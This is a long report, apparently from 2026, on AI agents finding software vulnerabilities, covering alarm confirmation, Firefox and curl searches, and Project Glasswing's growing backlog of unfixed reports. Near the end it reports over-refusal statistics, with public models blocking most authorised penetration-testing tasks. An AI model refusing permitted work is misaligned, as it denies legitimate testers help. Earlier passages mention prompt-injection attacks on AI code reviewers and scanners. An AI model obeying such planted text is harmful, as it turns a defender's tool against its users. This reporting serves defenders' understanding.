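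A better detection rate hardly helps, because clean changes are so much more common than flawed ones. With the 92% detection rate that OpenAI reported for Aardvark and the same false alarm rate, 27% of the alarms would be real. To make half of them real without improving detection, the shop would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 1.6%. Fewer than 2% of changes may be flawed, too. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs, and at that rate only one in six of the shop's alarms would be real.

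Confirming suspected flaws with a working attack changes the result much more. Suppose the agent can build such an attack for three-quarters of the real flaws it suspects, and that one false alarm in twenty also passes this test.

| Method | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan alone, 80% detection | 3.2 | 9.8 | 25% |
| Scan alone, 92% detection | 3.7 | 9.8 | 27% |
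| Scan at 80%, then a working test | 2.4 | 0.5 | 83% |

The programmers now get about three alarms a day, and most are worth their time. But the shop catches 2.4 of its four flaws, down from 3.2, because some real flaws are hard to trigger on demand. In the DARPA final, one planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but systems that ran each proof only once discarded some valid ones.

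The scanner alerts in the final show how large the loss can be. Eight of the 13 alerts were real and five were false. Trail of Bits' system classified an alert only when it had a matching proof, so it classified just one, correctly. A system that used a language model to assess the alerts classified all 13 and got 10 right. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe. The shop would do better to put its unconfirmed alarms in a slower queue than to delete them, though only about 8% of them would be real.

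Confirmation also makes repeated scans more practical. Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can give different results. If two scans were independent, running both would raise detection from 80% to 96%, but would also raise the false alarms from about 10 a day to 19. Without a way to discard most of those, the extra scan would mainly create work. (Scans by the same model probably miss many of the same flaws, so the real gain would be smaller.)

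Clinton reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% as the company gained confidence in its review agents, which it had required to prove their findings. The figure counts comments rather than confirmed flaws, so it is more evidence of trust in the agents than of their accuracy. Anthropic also examined the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website and judged that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of them.

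### Where to run the test

A team can run an AI test at several points, and each suits a different kind of flaw.

| When | Cost | Delay | Coverage | Risk of damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each change | Low per run, but multiplied by the number of changes | Usually short, but the programmer may have to wait | The change and related code | Low in a sandbox |
| Nightly | One run for a day's changes | Up to a day | How the day's changes work together | Low in a sandbox |
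| Before release | High for a deep scan or full penetration test | Hours to weeks | The whole program in a realistic copy | Low if the copy is separate |
| Live system | High, including supervision | The flaw is already exposed | Real settings and connections | Highest |

Codex Security can review a pull request when it opens or after every later revision. A team can set the pipeline to reject a change if a finding is severe enough. The first scan of a large repository may take several hours, but later scans focus on new changes. OpenAI suggests reserving deep scans, which repeat the analysis more broadly, for critical systems.

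An agent described as "continuous" may not check each change as it arrives. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) announced scheduled scans in April after customers asked for ongoing coverage. Anthropic retired that version in November. Its replacement has no fixed timetable, but looks for new commits and adjusts how much it scans according to their risk and complexity. The new version uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, according to the company's *Claude Security*.

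Anthropic's own pipeline combines several of these stages. Some agents suggest security improvements while others write the code, and review agents examine each pull request. Before major launches, outside penetration testers attack a staging environment, a working copy of the service. Clinton says the flaws that survive to this stage are among the hardest to find, and often arise because one service was built on wrong assumptions about another. A scan of a single change could easily miss these flaws, so Anthropic is adding continuous AI tests of the staging environment.

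Cost limits how much of this a smaller team can do. Both companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so the bill grows with the amount of code and the number of changes. Classmethod's *I tried doing vulnerability scanning, detection, and remediation all in one go* describes a trial of the version that Anthropic has since retired. That version would start only with at least $600 left in the budget, even to scan a few hundred lines in one file, though this was a reserve and not the price of the scan. For the new version, Anthropic offered large customers up to $25,000 of free use a month for two months, which gives some idea of the bills it expects. Clinton expects each scan to cost less as models improve, but Anthropic's total cost to rise as it writes more code.

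### Who uses these tests, and what worries them

The available figures on adoption come from a survey by Intruder, which sells security testing and so has an interest in the results. The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026) reports that Intruder surveyed 500 security and engineering leaders in the United States and Britain. 55% said that their organisations used AI penetration testing across their systems, and another 36% had tried it. Fewer than 1% had no plans to try it.

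Other answers suggest that many of these users still test rarely. Although 68% of the organisations released code at least daily, 47% went more than a month between full penetration tests of even their most frequently tested application. Only 4% of the leaders thought they tested often enough. Between tests, 42% accepted the risk and released code without extra security checks. Intruder benefits if people believe there is a gap to fill, which is a reason for some caution about these numbers too.

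When Intruder asked about the main barriers, 40% of the leaders named data privacy and 36% named safety on production systems, the ones customers use. Another 28% doubted that auditors and regulators would accept an AI tester's report. Only a quarter chose the quality of the tests, though this figure reflects the leaders' concerns rather than how good the tests are.

Privacy is a practical worry because a hosted scanner needs access to a company's source code and produces a list of weaknesses that the company may not have fixed yet. Anthropic's hosted product does not offer zero data retention, meaning that the supplier keeps none of a customer's data. Customers who need that can use the plug-in, which runs on their own machines. OpenAI warns that anybody who can see a pull request can also see the findings Codex Security posts there. On a public project, attackers could learn of a flaw this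 way before the fix is ready.

An agent that reads a code change and attacks a sandbox copy of the service avoids most of the risk that live testing poses to production systems, but it can still do harm if it has too many permissions. OpenAI's locally run scanner has the same permissions as the person who starts it and runs without asking for approval, so the company tells users to remove unrelated passwords and keys before running it.

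Scanning code from strangers can also expose the scanner to attack. Anthropic's plug-in treats text in a repository as material to examine, not as instructions, but the company says this does not protect against a repository built to attack the scanner. It advises running the whole session in a sandbox when scanning unfamiliar code. Attackers have already targeted AI reviewers in GitHub pipelines.

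## Firefox and curl: AI searches of two heavily tested programs

Testing each new change misses the flaws already in a program, some of which are decades old. In 2026, AI models searched the existing code of two open-source programs whose developers wrote publicly about the results. Mozilla makes the Firefox web browser and pays a security team to protect it. curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, depends on a small group of maintainers led by Daniel Stenberg. People had fuzzed and audited both programs for years, so other kinds of testing had missed most of what the models found.

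After Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox, Mozilla published *The zero-days are numbered* in April, arguing that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. If so, a determined defender could find and fix nearly all of a program's flaws, leaving few for attackers to find.

### From 22 fixes to 423

In Mozilla's first experiments with language models, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code without running it and raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla the results of a scan with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Those results led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla's engineers soon found dozens more themselves, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

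Mozilla's engineers built their own system on top of the one they used for fuzzing. It assigns each agent a single file and keeps only the flaws that the agent can trigger with a test case. The engineers watched the first runs live to correct mistakes, then ran many agents in parallel on temporary virtual machines. They also had to remove duplicates, triage the findings and get the fixes released, work that Mozilla describes as specific to each project.

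Once the system worked, switching to a better model was easy. Mozilla got early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and the model found 271 of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, up from 60 to 70 a month in February and March and 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

| How the bug was found | Fixed in April 2026 |
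| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

(Mozilla says that the three middle groups, 111 bugs in all, are roughly equal.)

Mozilla's AI system therefore found about four-fifths of the bugs. The other 78 or so would alone have made April a record month, since the monthly average in 2025 was 21.5, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla had noticed a sharp rise in reports from outsiders, some of whom were probably using AI too.

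Mozilla credits the increase from 22 to 271 to both the models and its better methods of directing them. Anthropic ran the first scan, and Mozilla had spent two months improving its own system before the larger one, so the increase does not reflect only the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

### How serious the Firefox flaws were

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity flaw. A moderate flaw can do as much harm but requires the victim to take unusual and complex steps. Low-severity flaws, such as those that cause a safe crash, do little harm.

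Mozilla rates a flaw high if a test case causes certain kinds of memory error, because it assumes that somebody could exploit the flaw with enough effort. It rarely builds an exploit to check. Mozilla accepts this cruder rating because working out which flaws are exploitable takes time and can go wrong, and it would rather spend the time on fixes. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs a second flaw to escape from it, and often a way around the operating system's protections as well. Security Boulevard therefore overstated the danger when it described the 180 as flaws that attackers could exploit simply by getting someone to visit a malicious page.

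Mozilla usually keeps its bug reports private for months after a fix, but it made a dozen of the reports on these flaws public early. One described a 20-year-old mistake in code for transforming documents, and another a 15-year-old mistake in the code for labelling parts of a web form. Fuzzers had missed a third bug for years because it appeared only in an extremely long table. Several of the reports described bugs that let an attacker escape the sandbox, a kind that fuzzing is poor at finding.

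The records of failed attempts are just as informative. Human researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects in the most privileged part of the browser. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter those objects, rather than fixing each case separately. The agents tried this route many times and failed every time.

Fixing the Firefox flaws took far more people than finding flaws did in most of the experiments described so far. Over 100 people contributed code, while others triaged reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla says the volume meant months of long days. Few open-source projects could call on that many people at short notice.

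### Firefox since April

New flaws continued to turn up in Firefox. Mozilla (2026) credited Amy Burnett of OpenAI with finding two of the high-impact flaws fixed in August's Firefox 154, and outside researchers with finding others. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that Firefox 159, released in late October, had 167 security patches. By November, Mozilla had been running its own AI searches for about nine months. That month, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

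These figures make it hard to tell whether the pace has slowed. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group the memory bugs it found itself under a single public entry but now publishes one for each bug. Three of the grouped entries in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. The change therefore increases the number of entries even if the number of flaws stays the same.

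Mozilla also sped up its releases in September. Five new versions came out in the roughly ten weeks between Firefox 154 and Firefox 159, an average of one every two weeks, compared with one every four or five weeks in the summer. Firefox 159 has 167 patches, about half of those 316 bugs, but it also covers about half as much time. This rough comparison suggests that Mozilla was fixing flaws almost as fast in late October as in April. But a single release is weak evidence, and one round of updates to Chrome and Firefox at the end of September fixed only a little over 100 flaws in total (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities*).

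### curl's bug bounty and the worthless reports

curl is much smaller than Firefox, at about 176,000 lines of code, but more widely used. Stenberg estimates that its library, libcurl, runs in some 30 billion installations, mostly inside other companies' products.

In 2019 the curl project started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine flaws. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). Then chatbots made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. In the talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg described reports that named functions curl does not have, or treated the mere use of a common function as a flaw. The reports were long and elaborate, and a maintainer had to check every claim.

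Large numbers of these reports arrived in May 2025, and a threat to ban the senders did not stop them, according to It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026). The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

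Mozilla kept its bounty but made it stricter. From March it paid only for reports with a simple test case that its team could reproduce, and it gave its own automated tools seven days to find a flaw before an outsider could claim it. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) gives a rise in duplicate reports as the reason. A large organisation can run that kind of filter, but for a small one it was simpler to stop paying bounties.

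The worthless reports to curl had almost disappeared by spring. From about March, the project instead received a stream of mostly accurate AI-assisted reports, which Stenberg (2026) calls "high quality chaos" in *curl up 2026 summary*. The end of the rewards may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but it cannot explain why so many good reports arrived, which is probably due to better models.

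Accurate reports turned out to be harder on the maintainers, who could not just reject them. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 so that they could rest. From 26 October, they told researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people could help with them. Stenberg admits in *Scrutinize our assessments* and other posts from that autumn that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws, and writes that the team sees no way to avoid it.

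### What Mythos Preview found in curl

Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it, so somebody else ran the scan and sent him the report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three others were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also explained about 20 ordinary bugs, with almost no false positives.

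Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools, though he allowed that it might do better on other programs. But he also called AI tools significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser, and warned that projects that don't use them leave flaws for attackers to find.

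His evidence supports the modest version of this judgement. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools, chiefly from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl. Mythos Preview searched the code after those fixes, so the scan is weak evidence of how it would have done on the earlier code. The curl review confirmed suspected flaws by rereading the code, whereas Mozilla's agents had to trigger each flaw.

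A second report came in November from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for searching important open-source projects. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| | Mythos Preview, May | OSS Scanner, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs, or wrong | 3 | 4 |

Only 11% of the 45 November claims were confirmed vulnerabilities, but 41 described a real problem in the code. The scanner was therefore much better at finding mistakes than at identifying which ones mattered for security. The team had also recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, which moved some findings into the "ordinary bug" row. The fix suggested in one report would have created the vulnerability it described.

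Few of these bugs had ever affected a user. Stenberg complains that AI tools find odd combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and he said curl might leave the service if the findings stayed so trivial. But two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher had used the same scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl in years. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. It was only the third flaw the project had rated high severity since 2021, and the team released its next version two weeks early to fix it.

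That flaw was a memory error in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a standard way of sending web traffic. The May report listed HTTP/2 among the areas scanned, but the scan found no memory errors. It missed this one unless the error was added to the code later.

### Whether the flaws are running out

By November, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. Most of this increase probably came from better searching, since curl's programmers are unlikely to have suddenly become careless. The same is true of the Firefox increase in April. A rise in discoveries therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a program has become less safe.

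A drop in the number of vulnerabilities fixed doesn't necessarily mean that a program has become safer, either. curl fixed about 18 in its June release, 9 in September's and 22 in October's, going by the running totals in Stenberg's posts. The project refused reports for all of July, so people had less time to send any before the September release.

Discoveries can also become rare because a tool has found most of the flaws it can detect. Suppose a program has 400 flaws, a particular tool can detect 160 of them, and each scan finds half of the detectable flaws that remain. Four scans would find 80, 40, 20 and 10 flaws. The discovery rate would have fallen by almost 90%, but 250 flaws, more than 60% of the total, would still be there. A different model might then detect some of these, and the number of discoveries would rise sharply again. This may be what happened when OpenAI's model found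 81 more flaws in Firefox, though some of those could have been new.

New code also adds flaws. If the programmers in this example introduced ten detectable flaws between scans, the tool would never run out of flaws to find, and its results would level off at ten per scan. curl receives about ten changes a day, many of them bug fixes, which can also be wrong or incomplete. Stenberg reports that whenever curl publishes a set of fixes, researchers use AI to search them for omissions. AI reviewers now check curl's changes before the maintainers accept them, but he says some bugs still get through. Mozilla also worries about its own prediction, because if AI writes more of a program, the code may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws could then multiply faster than anyone finds them.

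The overlap between the flaws found by independent searches is a better test than the discovery rate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. Similarly, if one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are in both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200. If only eight were in both, the estimate would be 1,000. These estimates tend to be too low for software, because two models are likely to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. OpenAI's count of 81 flaws can't be used this way because it excludes any that Mozilla already knew about.

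The best evidence that flaws are becoming scarcer is that most of curl's are minor. Aisle, which has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than anyone else, says the easy ones are long gone and the rest are in old or easily forgotten parts of the code. Aisle sells the tool that found those 35, but Stenberg agrees that new ones are getting harder to find. SecurityWeek says there are no public reports of successful attacks on users through a flaw in curl.

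The claim that defenders can find every flaw is still a forecast, however. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's old bugs, and Stenberg does not expect the reports to curl to decline for at least several months.

Redesigns like the one that stopped Mozilla's agents reduce the number of flaws more reliably, because they remove a whole class of them at once and protect future code. They also have limits. Stenberg calculates that the often-suggested rewrite of curl in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, would have avoided only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities.

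### Why most software is different

Firefox and curl are poor guides to other programs because both had been repaired for decades before AI searched them, and both had people who could tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. AI companies also offered to search them because so many people depend on them. Stenberg expects any project that has never had an AI scan to find a huge number of bugs in its first one. In a neglected program, that scan could find many serious bugs, with nobody to work through them.

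Most Firefox users also receive fixes automatically. curl's maintainers can release a corrected version, but the copies inside cars, medical devices, printers and dishwashers change only if the manufacturer updates them. Stenberg (2026), in a post shortly before *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, recounts that in 2026 a large American power company found an outdated copy of libcurl on its Windows computers and asked the curl project to upgrade it. He had to refuse because another application had installed the file, and replacing it without knowing how that application's makers had built it would probably have made the application crash. He advised the company to find out which program used the file and ask its makers for an update.

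## Project Glasswing: flaws found faster than they are fixed

Mozilla had more than 100 people to fix the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in Firefox. It got access to the model through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software and knew of fixes for 629.

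### Restricted access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic started Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company kept Mythos Preview off general sale and gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain widely used software, including Cloudflare and Cisco. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the programme expanded in early June to include about 150 more organisations.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, explains the reasoning behind early access. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models soon. No company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and if somebody released one anyway, almost anyone could find and exploit flaws cheaply. Early access would give organisations time to repair their software first. The plan works only if users get fixes before attackers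 get comparable models, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of its success.

Two separate searches take place under the Glasswing name. The partners search their own products, and Anthropic searches open-source code.

### The count in May and in November

After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

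The open-source figures are more detailed. Anthropic (2026) tracks them on a public dashboard, and the table compares the latest counts with those Anthropic first published in May. A candidate is anything the models flagged as a possible flaw, before a person had looked at it.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
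| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the May candidates high or critical. The security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (91%) to be real, and 1,094 (62%) to be both real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the 62% rate to all 6,202 and expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate may be too high if the firms checked the most convincing candidates first.

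Anthropic said in May that maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high and critical flaws it had reported to them (14%), and 97 of the 1,596 it had reported across all severities (6%). The second count includes the first, so they had fixed only 22 of the 1,066 less serious flaws, about 2%. Maintainers were apparently dealing with the serious flaws first. Most of the less serious reports had also reached them without an independent check. The 97 fixes amount to 0.4% of all 23,019 candidates, but nobody had yet told maintainers about most of those.

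Anthropic gave three reasons for the low numbers. Most reports were only a few weeks old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the work of already overworked maintainers. It also said that high and critical flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That average probably covers only flaws already fixed, so it leaves out fixes that are taking longer.

By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws, twice the share in May. Between the two dates, reports rose by about 21 a day and known fixes by only about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws already reported, though some will turn out not to need a fix. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of reports by November, down from 91% in May, perhaps because many of the newer ones had only just arrived.

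### The public ledger and its auditor

Anthropic also keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry shows little more than a hash, a short code calculated from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The entry shows the finding's status and severity once the maintainer has the report, and shows the project's name only when the disclosure window closes.

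Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has audited the ledger several times. His *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that in June the ledger listed 27 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard mentioned 88 published advisories. The table below combines Garrity's September audit, from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), with the November figures from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

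| Status in the ledger | September | November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Disclosed to the maintainer, not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| Total | 2,736 | 7,349 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, and calls the result "a staggering failure". But the dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over roughly the same period. The ledger and the dashboard show almost the same number of flaws reported by Anthropic (5,083 and 5,087), so the dispute is about how many of those the maintainers have fixed.

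The disclosure window probably explains part of the gap. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a fix before it publishes the details, and until then the ledger may still list a fixed flaw as disclosed. The delay can't explain all of it, because the 45 days should have passed by November for nearly all of the 421 fixes known in early September. Garrity has also traced 442 entries in CVE, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger's figure of 217 is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws maintainers have fixed, and very likely an undercount.

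VulnCheck also reads the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Such duplicates are less worrying for users but worse for maintainers. Poireault reports that Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, whereas the November dashboard counts 3,225. Anthropic says it lowered the total after discovering that many reports duplicated its other findings, so some overworked maintainers probably received the same bug more than once. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, and if they are as common among the other candidates, the figure of 37,966 is too high by thousands.

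They also affect the meaning of the 94% "true positive" rate that Anthropic reports. This is the share of reviewed findings that an outside firm judged real. It includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. Maintainers apply a stricter test. Among the findings in the September ledger with ratings from both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

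### Where the reports wait

A person first has to check each candidate. Anthropic uses six outside firms, which reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to do this. The firms had reviewed 8% of the candidates by May and 17% by November, but the number left unreviewed rose from about 21,000 to nearly 32,000 because the models kept finding more. In June, Garrity estimated that reporting all the May candidates at the pace of the first two months would take 2.4 years.

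Confirmed flaws then wait again to be reported to maintainers. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports through this reviewed route. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it and its partners lack the capacity to report the rest any faster. In May it said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

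Waiting may lead to duplicated work even if no attacker finds the flaw. Garrity found 18 published flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In another case, the security company Aisle found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived.

Anthropic responded in October by letting projects skip the check. Projects that enrol in OSS Scanner, the service that sent curl its 45 reports, receive findings directly from the model. This shortens Anthropic's queue by shifting triage to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes the projects that most need help.

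Somebody must then write a fix that removes the flaw without breaking anything else. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), guidance from a foundation that hosts open-source projects, asks people who report flaws to have a model draft a fix, then test and review it themselves. It warns that the final fix may look quite different, because maintainers know the code better and can direct a model more effectively. A draft therefore saves maintainers at most some of the work. It can also be wrong, as many of the automatic fixes for the DARPA flaws were.

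Companies that fix their own code move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security scanner to business customers, they used it to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, compared with the 97 open-source fixes known at about the same time. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview, so a better model was not what made the difference. Anthropic attributes the speed to ownership, since a company can change its own program without going through coordinated disclosure or waiting for a volunteer. (It did not say how many flaws the scanner had found, so nobody can work out a rate.)

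Anthropic also gave $4 million directly to open-source security organisations and later set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for the use of a model, which can help a project check reports and draft fixes, but they don't pay a maintainer to review them.

### The partners' unpublished results

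In October, Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own open-source searches had found 5,500 by October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes the company as saying that more than 33,000 of these were high or critical. The company expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher" because only some of the partners had answered its survey. That extrapolation is shaky, since the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

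About 96% of the verified flaws are therefore in the partners' own software, which the public ledger doesn't cover. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had fixed, so the partners may have fixed most of the 129,000 or very few. Some indirect evidence suggests that they have been busy fixing flaws. Anthropic said in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

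The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about this lack of detail in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he welcomed the discoveries but found "something fishy about the data" and called it a big problem that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". Publishing details of unfixed flaws would put users at risk, as Anthropic argues, but publishing simple totals, such as how many flaws each partner has fixed, would not. The hashes in the ledger only partly address the criticism. They will let outsiders check that Anthropic has not rewritten a finding, but they can't show whether an unpublished finding is real. They also don't fully prove when Anthropic made it, because the dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash.

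### Whether Mythos Preview was unusually good

Schneier also said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader of the blog objected that nobody could be sure of that either without the data Anthropic had withheld.

Anthropic's case rests partly on outside tests. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of the cyber ranges AISI had at the time. XBOW said that on its benchmark the model was a "significant step up over all existing models." The model also came first on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks whose development Anthropic supported. Most of these tests measure how well a model attacks a system or writes an exploit, whereas Schneier was writing about finding flaws.

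Other AI tools also find many flaws. Todd cites VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, which counted 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities. By late September, VulnCheck could credit only 300 to Anthropic or Glasswing, so other AI tools must have found most of the 1,061. Anthropic's slow disclosure lowers its number, and the count ignores how hard each flaw was to find. But in the case of OpenSSL, another company, Aisle, found the same flaw first.

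Anthropic largely conceded the point in May, writing that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, but could not find the most sophisticated ones or exploit them as effectively as Mythos Preview. Its example was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a website, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. Even in attacks, Mythos Preview's lead depended on the harness, since a cheap one closed the gap in Booz Allen's test.

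The evidence therefore supports a lead in exploiting flaws in the spring of 2026, and a much smaller lead, if any, in ordinary searches for them. A restricted release could delay the spread of the ability to exploit flaws, but it had little effect on the ability to find them because attackers could already search with other models.

### How much time the restriction bought

Anthropic has widened access in stages. In August it let more defenders use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which gives customers the model's results without direct control of the model. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access for vetted applicants. Anthropic's publicly available models still block most security work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

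The safeguards affect legitimate penetration testers as well as criminals. In an Anthropic test of 50 attack tasks, the public version of Claude Opus 5.5 refused all of them at the first prompt. The version for customers with Defense Access, the broadest level, blocked 46. Only Red Team Access, which covers authorised penetration testing, blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. Todd reports that only organisations can apply for Red Team Access and that a review takes a few weeks. A small firm that wants to test its own network with these models may therefore have to wait, while an attacker can use a model from elsewhere.

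Models comparable to Mythos Preview arrived within months. With its safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took over a harder range than the one Mythos Preview had finished in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished the same range as Mythos Preview in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's restrictions do not apply to either company. Based on Kimi K3's single success, the head start over a Chinese competitor lasted eight months at most.

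The eight-month restriction gave Mozilla enough time to fix the first 271 flaws, which it did in a single release. Other partners with their own engineers and products could probably use the time well too, although too few have published their fix rates to confirm this. Eight months was far too short for open-source projects, whose maintainers had fixed one in eight of the reported flaws after seven months. More people to check reports and write fixes would have helped these projects more than a longer restriction.

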